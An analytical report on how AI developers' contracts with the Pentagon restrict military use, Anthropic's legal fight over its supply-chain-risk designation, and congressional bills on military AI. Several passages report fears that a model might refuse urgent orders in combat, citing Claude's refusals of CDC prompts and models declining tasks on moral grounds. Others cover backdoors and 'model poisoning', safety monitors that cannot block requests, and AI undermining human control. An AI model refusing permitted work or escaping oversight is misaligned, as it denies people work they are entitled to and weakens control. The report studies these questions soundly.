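On 4 February 2025 Google removed the section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement text, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

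Google's blog post explaining the rewrite, *Responsible AI*, does not mention the weapons pledge. Google argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since written frameworks companies could follow, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. It said it would now assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. It is harder for an outsider to check whether Google has weighed benefits against risks properly than whether it has built a weapon.

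The same post announced an update to Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, which now addressed the risk of an AI system "deliberately undermining human control". Google's policies became less explicit about weapons and more explicit about loss of control on the same day, so a developer's position on one issue is not a reliable guide to its position on the other.

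### Amodei's two exceptions

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out tasks in several steps (CDAO, 2025). The announcement mentioned no restrictions on use, but at least Anthropic had some. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February 2026 that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had "never been included" in its contracts with the Pentagon.

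Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He wrote that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record reveals little, but a model could combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have satisfied him. The exception covers only mass domestic surveillance, so it doesn't protect foreigners or an American whom an agency is investigating individually.

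His argument about weapons was mostly about whether the product was safe and reliable. He said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk, and that without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained soldiers do. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and conceded that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too.

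That concession makes the weapons exception provisional. Amodei didn't say who should decide when models have become reliable enough, and the Pentagon can argue that it should, because it tests weapons and is accountable for their use. Improved models would not remove the reason for the surveillance exception, since they would be better at the surveillance he feared.

The Pentagon saw the surveillance exception as a threat to ordinary work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic wanted to stop the department from using any public database, and that this would hurt military readiness. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites New York Times reporting that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, but wanted a binding promise about unclassified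 commercial data on Americans. The talks failed, and the government moved to exclude the company.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours, published extracts from it on 28 February 2026, and added to them on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language is narrower than this summary.

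The agreement first allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. This is essentially the "any lawful use" term that Hegseth demanded in January. The clauses that follow either limit this permission or repeat what the law already requires.

OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause prohibits nothing unless another rule requires human control. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every strike.

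This clause alone would not stop an OpenAI model from directing the drone that hunts armoured vehicles along a road for two hours, provided the drone had passed its reviews and no other policy required a person to control each attack.

**Other high-stakes decisions.** Here too, the model is barred from taking over a decision only if the same authorities already require a human to approve it.

Under the directive, any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing". The Pentagon already had that obligation. The quoted sentence also implies that the department may put AI into such systems.

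In intelligence work, the department must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several intelligence laws and orders. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

The department may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as permitted by law, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police.

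Critics concluded that these clauses added almost nothing to existing law. Transformer argued that monitoring with a single constraint might not count as "unconstrained", and that data for sale might not count as "private information". The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse such data could amount to mass surveillance, and that no law forbids it. The critics had the stronger argument about the 28 February wording, because it did not clearly exclude the practice that Amodei had objected to.

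The amendment of 2 March improved OpenAI's position. Its first sentence provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the department's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Buying such data is lawful, so this restriction appears to go beyond existing law. OpenAI also reported the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the two published sentences omit this commitment.

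Tech Policy Press asked what "intentional" and "deliberate" mean for incidental collection, in which an agency picks up Americans' data while pursuing someone else. Suppose an analyst has a purchased database covering 50 million phones, most of them owned by Americans, and asks the model to find the associates of one foreign suspect. The model would search everyone's records, but the analyst means to monitor only the suspect. The published wording does not make clear whether this search counts as deliberate surveillance of Americans.

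### What cloud-only deployment adds

OpenAI's reply to its critics relies heavily on technical safeguards. Under the agreement, its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls, and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argues that the agreement could not support a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board. OpenAI can also check for itself whether anyone is crossing its red lines by running classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government.

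These measures have the advantage of not depending on what "human control" means. A weapon that needs a distant server is also much less useful when an enemy can jam the connection. But a model in the cloud could still pick targets from images and send the coordinates to a drone, which might not need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment does even less to prevent surveillance, because an agency would want to analyse bulk data in a data centre anyway. To prevent surveillance, OpenAI has to rely on its filters, its staff and the amended wording.

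The filters could conflict with the permission for all lawful purposes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, asked which provision would take precedence if the safety software blocked a lawful use. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over that software, but the published extracts don't resolve this. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Tillipman called the wider American practice of regulating AI through contracts "flexible yet profoundly inadequate".

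OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so relaxing those rules later would not widen the permitted uses. The published extracts only partly support this, though an unpublished clause could confirm it. The sentence on testing gives the 2023 date of Directive 3000.09, but the weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objected that contracts do not usually fix the law as it stood at signing, and that the department can change many of the rules itself. The question became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered an update to the directive.

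OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It also says that it asked the department to offer every developer the same terms, and that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. The commentator thezvi disputed this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Anthropic's arrangement already had monitoring classifiers, engineers on site and red lines written into the contract. If that is right, the two companies' safeguards differ less than OpenAI suggested, and Anthropic's prohibitions were more direct.

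### Google, the other suppliers and Mistral

Google's classified deal with the Pentagon became public on 28 April 2026. The Information reported the terms, and The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters account of that report, which Reuters could not verify. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the models are not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance at home or weapons that act autonomously, which includes selecting targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

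The Next Web read "should not" as advice rather than a prohibition. The last phrase is also weak because it could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would make mass surveillance acceptable with appropriate oversight. OpenAI says it controls its filters, while Google has reportedly agreed to change its own on request. Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to support national security as part of "a broad consortium" of companies (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

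More than 580 employees had urged Pichai to refuse all classified work, arguing that the company could not otherwise guarantee that its AI would not contribute to harm. Google did withdraw in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had reviewed records showing the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google still seems to distinguish between general-purpose tools and custom weapons work, though its principles no longer include a pledge not to build weapons.

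On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, noted that Anthropic was not among them. The announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, permits "lawful operational use" and mentions no exceptions. The department said it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor and to give troops access to a range of AI tools.

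The French developer Mistral takes a position much closer to the Pentagon's. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business." Defence brings in 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue. In February 2025 the company partnered with the German defence firm Helsing (OECD, *Helsing and Mistral partner to develop AI-driven defence systems*, 2025). That December it received a three-year agreement covering the French armed forces, with the option of running its models on the military's own premises (Army Recognition, *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*). Mensch's position at least avoids promising limits on use that Mistral could not enforce on a customer's own servers.

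### The limits of the published record

In July, Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the terms were identical, whether the Pentagon had offered any company language that it had not offered Anthropic, whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February, and how xAI's February agreement differed from the later ones. Her questions suggest that the public record did not contain the answers.

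OpenAI chose which passages to publish, and Google's terms come from an anonymous source. Definitions or an order of precedence elsewhere in a contract, or a side agreement, could strengthen or cancel a clause that looks clear by itself. The texts also don't show how the military uses the models, whether a filter has ever blocked a request, or whether a company would end a contract over a breach. The table therefore compares only what the developers have stated or reportedly agreed to.

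| Company | Date | What it refuses | What enforces the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2018 | Weapons; surveillance that violates international norms | Its own review; it deleted the list in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Developing or using weapons; no longer all military use | Its own usage policy |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations, even for agencies with exceptions | Usage policy and individual contracts |
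| Meta | November 2024 | Military use, except by the US, four allies and their contractors | Licence terms; Meta can't monitor or recall downloaded copies |
| xAI | February 2026 | Terms not public | Unknown |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Mass domestic surveillance; fully autonomous weapons | Contract terms, and willingness to lose the business |
| OpenAI | February and March 2026 | Deliberate domestic surveillance, bought data included; directing autonomous weapons where other rules require human control | Contract, cloud-only deployment, filters, cleared staff and the right to terminate |
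| Google | April 2026 (reported) | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" occur without appropriate oversight | No veto; filters adjustable at the government's request |
| Mistral | May 2026 | No use by defence customers, according to its chief executive's stated position | Not applicable; the customer decides |

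## Court and procurement records: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Most of the Pentagon's AI contracts are secret, but Anthropic's lawsuits have made public many documents about its dispute with the Pentagon, including emails, an internal risk memo and sworn declarations. These documents are better evidence of officials' reasons than speeches are, because officials wrote some of them before any lawsuit. Two courts have reached opposite results on essentially the same record.

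### From contract talks to an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account. Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, on facts that neither side genuinely disputes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

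Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, so the military could use Claude for work that the public one appears to rule out. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while those bans were in force.

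Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The monitoring that thezvi counted among the strengths of Anthropic's arrangement was therefore weaker than it sounded. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if someone had told it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on what it knew about its models' failures, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

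Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth, referring to the talks with Anthropic, said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security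 and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

The two threats make more sense as ways to pressure a supplier than as judgments about security, since it is hard to see how Claude could be both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

### The orders of 27 February

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He also called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon.

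A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer emails from airlines.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made two designations on 3 March. One used 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 because it feared tampering in the global supply of computer equipment. The other used 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power, in September 2025.

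On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, telling him "I think we are very close here." The same day, The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologized for the memo's tone and said he had written it within hours of the two posts and OpenAI's deal. He also offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

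Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because challenges under the 2018 act go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while its other claims belonged in a district court. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the orders and the first designation. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors".

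On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war. Fighting with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

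### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A contract that forbids a lawful operation lets a private company partly decide how the country fights, even if the company has good reasons. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president who uses force badly.

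In a declaration to the court, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He argued that a commander under missile attack might have two minutes to decide and would hardly have time to call a supplier.

The Pentagon also argues that a model that refuses a task during an operation could lead to deaths. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic intervening, because Anthropic decides how to train Claude, and a model that has learned to decline some requests might decline an urgent one. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but soldiers in combat couldn't wait for that. The department tests each model before using it, but testing can't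 cover every situation in a war.

In his memo, Michael called the model a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In later filings, the government focused on future versions, which it said Anthropic might secretly alter to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

Finally, a supplier's terms can bind a chain of contractors. Claude often reaches the military inside other companies' products, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove it. If one contractor builds planning software on Claude and a second builds a logistics tool on that software, an officer using the tool might depend on Anthropic's terms without having seen them. The government's lawyers therefore argued that ordinary procurement powers would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor.

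The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that any vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". Lawfare's analysis finds serious legal problems with the designation but accepts that Claude raised some concerns about the vendor's reliability.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. The litigation was about whether the Pentagon could go further.

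### Anthropic's case

Amodei wrote that the two exceptions covered "high-level usage areas" and gave Anthropic no part in operational decisions. In his emails to Michael, he had presented both largely as facts about the product. He said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that in surveillance work it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. On this view, Anthropic was stating the limits of its product, as a manufacturer does when it gives a crane's maximum load.

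Anthropic also answered the sabotage charge with sworn declarations. It said that once Claude is running on a Pentagon system, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It added that the model doesn't change by itself, and that the department and its cloud providers test any replacement before approving it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

The government changed its argument. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or switch it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning a corrupted new version of Claude.

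Michael had also accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning the use of Claude during active operations. The only evidence for this in the record is a remark that one unnamed executive made to a software vendor. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's competence, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Amodei had told the department before 27 February that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use during active operations.

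Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly. The bans covered agencies with no part in national defence, and Hegseth's post covered private business unrelated to the military. The department had vetted, cleared and praised the company for two years while the same two restrictions applied.

Anthropic's answer is weakest on refusals, because proving that nobody can tamper with a deployed model doesn't prove that it will follow instructions. But every supplier's models have this problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The only remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was how far the government trusted the company itself.

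### Two courts, two definitions

The 2010 law concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. In her August order, Lin read this as covering covert attacks, such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and she found no basis for suspecting that it would turn to sabotage.

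The 2018 act refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of threats ends with "otherwise manipulate". In September the D.C. Circuit held, two to one, that this wording does not require malice. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

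| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Hostile motive | Required | Not required |
| Main evidence | The 27 February posts; the memo's complaints about the press; the "very close" email; proof that Anthropic can't reach deployed models | Claude's refusals at one agency; Anthropic's objection that a potential operation would break its terms; its control over training and updates |
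| Why officials acted | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Excused by urgency, and harmless |
| Milder alternatives | No sign that officials considered any | The Pentagon had shown that none was available |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation and the 27 February orders | Designation stands |

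Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). The other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

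Henderson would have required the same malicious intent under the 2018 act as under the older law. Anthropic had argued similarly that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it, and so covers only similarly hostile acts. The majority could reply that the same list includes extracting data, which a supplier might do without ill will.

The majority's reading is hard to limit. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, ordinary training, safety guardrails and usage restrictions can now count as manipulation if they risk disrupting a government function. Congress would hardly have needed to write "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" if the statute already covered innocent design choices. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis, another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics contractor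 that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

The courts also disagreed about procedure. For a designation under the 2010 law, Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but his six letters to committees discussed none. Lin held that these errors mattered. The D.C. Circuit judged the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice under the 2018 act harmless, partly because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change Hegseth's mind. The department had reaffirmed its designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

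Anthropic won only part of its California case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken either no action or no final action.

### Why officials acted

The different statutes explain how one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why the courts disagreed over free speech. Both courts accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements and that the government had harmed the company. Lin found that the statements were a substantial reason for the harm, while the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between the two.

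Michael's memo supports both explanations. According to the memo, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, when it supposedly asked for an approval role, when it acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally when it questioned an operation. It is remarkable that officials listed press criticism as a security risk at all. Lin put most weight on that complaint, but the memo put the contract terms first.

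The timing doesn't settle the question either. Officials punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's public refusal, which is consistent with retaliation for speech. But Hegseth had set the deadline and named the penalty two days before that statement. By then the dispute was already in the newspapers, so officials could have been reacting to the refusal, the publicity or both.

OpenAI accepted the lawful-use clause, published its own red lines and publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic, and the Pentagon still signed with it. Publicly stating red lines was therefore not enough to bring punishment. No developer is known to have refused the clause and said nothing in public, so nobody can tell whether the Pentagon would have designated such a company too.

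Anthropic's refusal of a contract term can explain why the Pentagon would end a contract, and perhaps why it would remove Claude from its contractors' products. But it does not easily explain why the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why contractors could do no business with Anthropic at all. The government later admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose that ban on contractors. Most likely, the refusal started the conflict and Anthropic's public defiance made the response harsher and broader. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore more convincing for the posts of 27 February than for the narrower designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

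Officials may also have wanted a public punishment to deter other suppliers from asking for restrictions, which would fit Hegseth's complaint about an attempt to "seize veto power". This motive concerns bargaining more than speech, but the punishment would still discourage companies from speaking.

The record contains little evidence that officials really feared sabotage. Michael was trying to close a deal with Anthropic two days after he called the company an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. Hegseth's ultimatum also implied that Anthropic could remove the danger by signing, but a company planning to sabotage its model could have signed too. The officials' conduct fits better with a milder worry, that Anthropic would be a difficult supplier in a crisis.

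Officials may have believed more of what Anthropic told them than their posts suggest. Hegseth called its concerns understandable, and Michael wrote in his memo that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Anthropic concluded from the models' weaknesses that people should stay in charge of certain decisions, while Michael concluded that the military could not depend on a vendor it didn't trust.

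### Anthropic's warnings as evidence against it

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported for Law360 on 10 November that a Trump-aligned think tank had filed a brief against the request, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world. The brief probably came from the America First Policy Institute, which says it filed the only outside brief for the government at the earlier stage. Anthropic's outside supporters at that stage included 149 former judges, former service secretaries and a group of Catholic theologians.

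The government had used Anthropic's statements in this way before. Amodei's January essay takes up 88 pages of the administrative record, the documents that the Pentagon certified as the basis for its decision. Michael's memo cited public statements by Amodei and others as a reason for distrust. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit also thought it significant that Anthropic had expressed concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy.

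A warning about frontier AI in general is poor evidence against one developer. If the danger of losing control of such models were a reason to exclude Anthropic, it would also be a reason to exclude OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon has approved for classified networks. But if a developer reported that one of its models sometimes refused orders on moral grounds in testing, a military buyer would be right to consider that, and could ask other suppliers to run the same test.

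Punishing a company for its general warnings could leave officials less informed. A developer seeking defence contracts would have a reason to publish fewer worrying results or describe them vaguely. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions could discourage debate among the people best placed to foresee catastrophic misuse. Companies would probably issue fewer warnings, though the ones they still issued would be more credible.

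The government opposed a full-court rehearing in a filing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept because two courts have disagreed about the motive for the same actions, and the majority's definition could reach so many suppliers. Full-court rehearings are rare. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) still thought one likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

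### Contractors, rivals and continued use

Agencies obeyed Trump's post within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, according to Lin's order. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of orders would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue, and multiple billions of dollars in 2026.

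The losses so far appear to be much smaller. Harris and Cho note that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February and had passed $47 billion by May. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so each year of it was worth at most about 0.7 per cent of the February figure. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States on 28 February, the day after the orders. The growth doesn't show that the orders were harmless, since Lin's injunction blocked most of them from late March. But if the refusal attracted customers, their spending would have offset some of the lost contract, making the refusal a less costly signal of sincerity.

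Contractors now work under a narrower but unclear rule. For example, a company might use Claude both to write radar software for the Pentagon and to run its own payroll. If a contracting officer applies the exclusion to the radar contract, the company must stop using Claude for the radar software but not necessarily for payroll. According to the note on Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe adds that, as of mid-October, the Pentagon had not posted the order in the government's contractor database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had also suggested that the exclusion covers some uses outside contract work, though it may not have the power to restrict those uses.

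By 1 May, eight suppliers had agreed to a "lawful operational use" clause for classified networks, which gave them access to work from which the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. The exclusion suggested that suppliers could lose a lot by refusing, but some of the eight might have accepted the clause anyway. Employees of two of them, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

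The government kept using Claude. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months. Evidence that officials had kept using Claude Gov and working with the company did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, which considered that work limited. The phase-out can explain the use of existing models, but it less convincingly explains the use of a new one. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model around mid-April.

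## Bill texts: Congress on military AI after the dispute

Neither court had to decide whether the military should let AI choose targets or search Americans' data. Congress can settle both questions by statute, and a statute would bind the Pentagon whichever developer it bought from. If Congress banned a use, a contract for "any lawful use" would no longer cover it, even if the developer had never asked for a limit.

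### The stand-alone bills

In the weeks before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft NDAA in June 2026, senators introduced at least five proposals on military AI. Liang reported that the sponsors were mostly Democrats.

Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced her bill on 2 June. It would ban the use of AI to select targets for nuclear weapons, which goes further than banning AI from deciding to launch them. A launch ban alone would still allow AI to choose which missile silos to hit, as long as a person decided to fire.

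Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Adam Schiff of California made separate proposals on autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang found the committee's eventual text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Mark Kelly's bill doesn't mention surveillance, so the more specific protections must come from Slotkin, Schiff or Gillibrand.

Kelly, an Arizona senator and former Navy combat pilot, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia on his bill of 4 June, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Most of the bill concerns autonomous weapons and related AI, though it would also create a Pentagon office to reduce civilian harm from all military operations. It has no clause on nuclear launch. Its central term, "ultimate human responsibility", means that a commander or operator can understand a weapon, can supervise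 it or stop it from using force, and can keep it within the law.

Kelly's bill would bar the military from fielding any weapon that could select and engage targets without human supervision until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation certified it. An independent team would first have to attack the weapon with jamming, false signals and other manipulation. The Pentagon would also have to retest the weapon after any significant software update. Retesting would partly address the government's fear, in the Anthropic litigation, that a new version of a model might behave differently from the one it had tested.

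Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced their bill on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence. According to Liang, the Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. So the committee's draft is a good guide to what Coons and Reed wanted on weapons, surveillance and nuclear launch.

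### What the committee wrote on weapons

The main provision is section 1647 of the draft, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces. The section begins by setting a Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. Liang concluded that the committee had largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Other sections would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and help the department use AI agents "at scale and speed".

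The section requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. The directive never defined "appropriate", and the committee tried to do so by creating two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk to human life if they failed, and Level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate to high risk. The section uses these levels to decide how much testing a weapon needs, but sets no required level of human involvement for either. A drone that hunts armoured vehicles along a road would presumably be Level 2, but it could still fire without anyone approving the strike.

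The committee was more specific about how people should be able to intervene. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon, stop it from using force at any stage of a mission, and take manual control if an enemy jams it. The weapon should also keep records of how it chose its targets. But all of this applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and everything except the record-keeping applies only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a drone designed to fly without a radio link could argue that remote intervention was never appropriate to its design.

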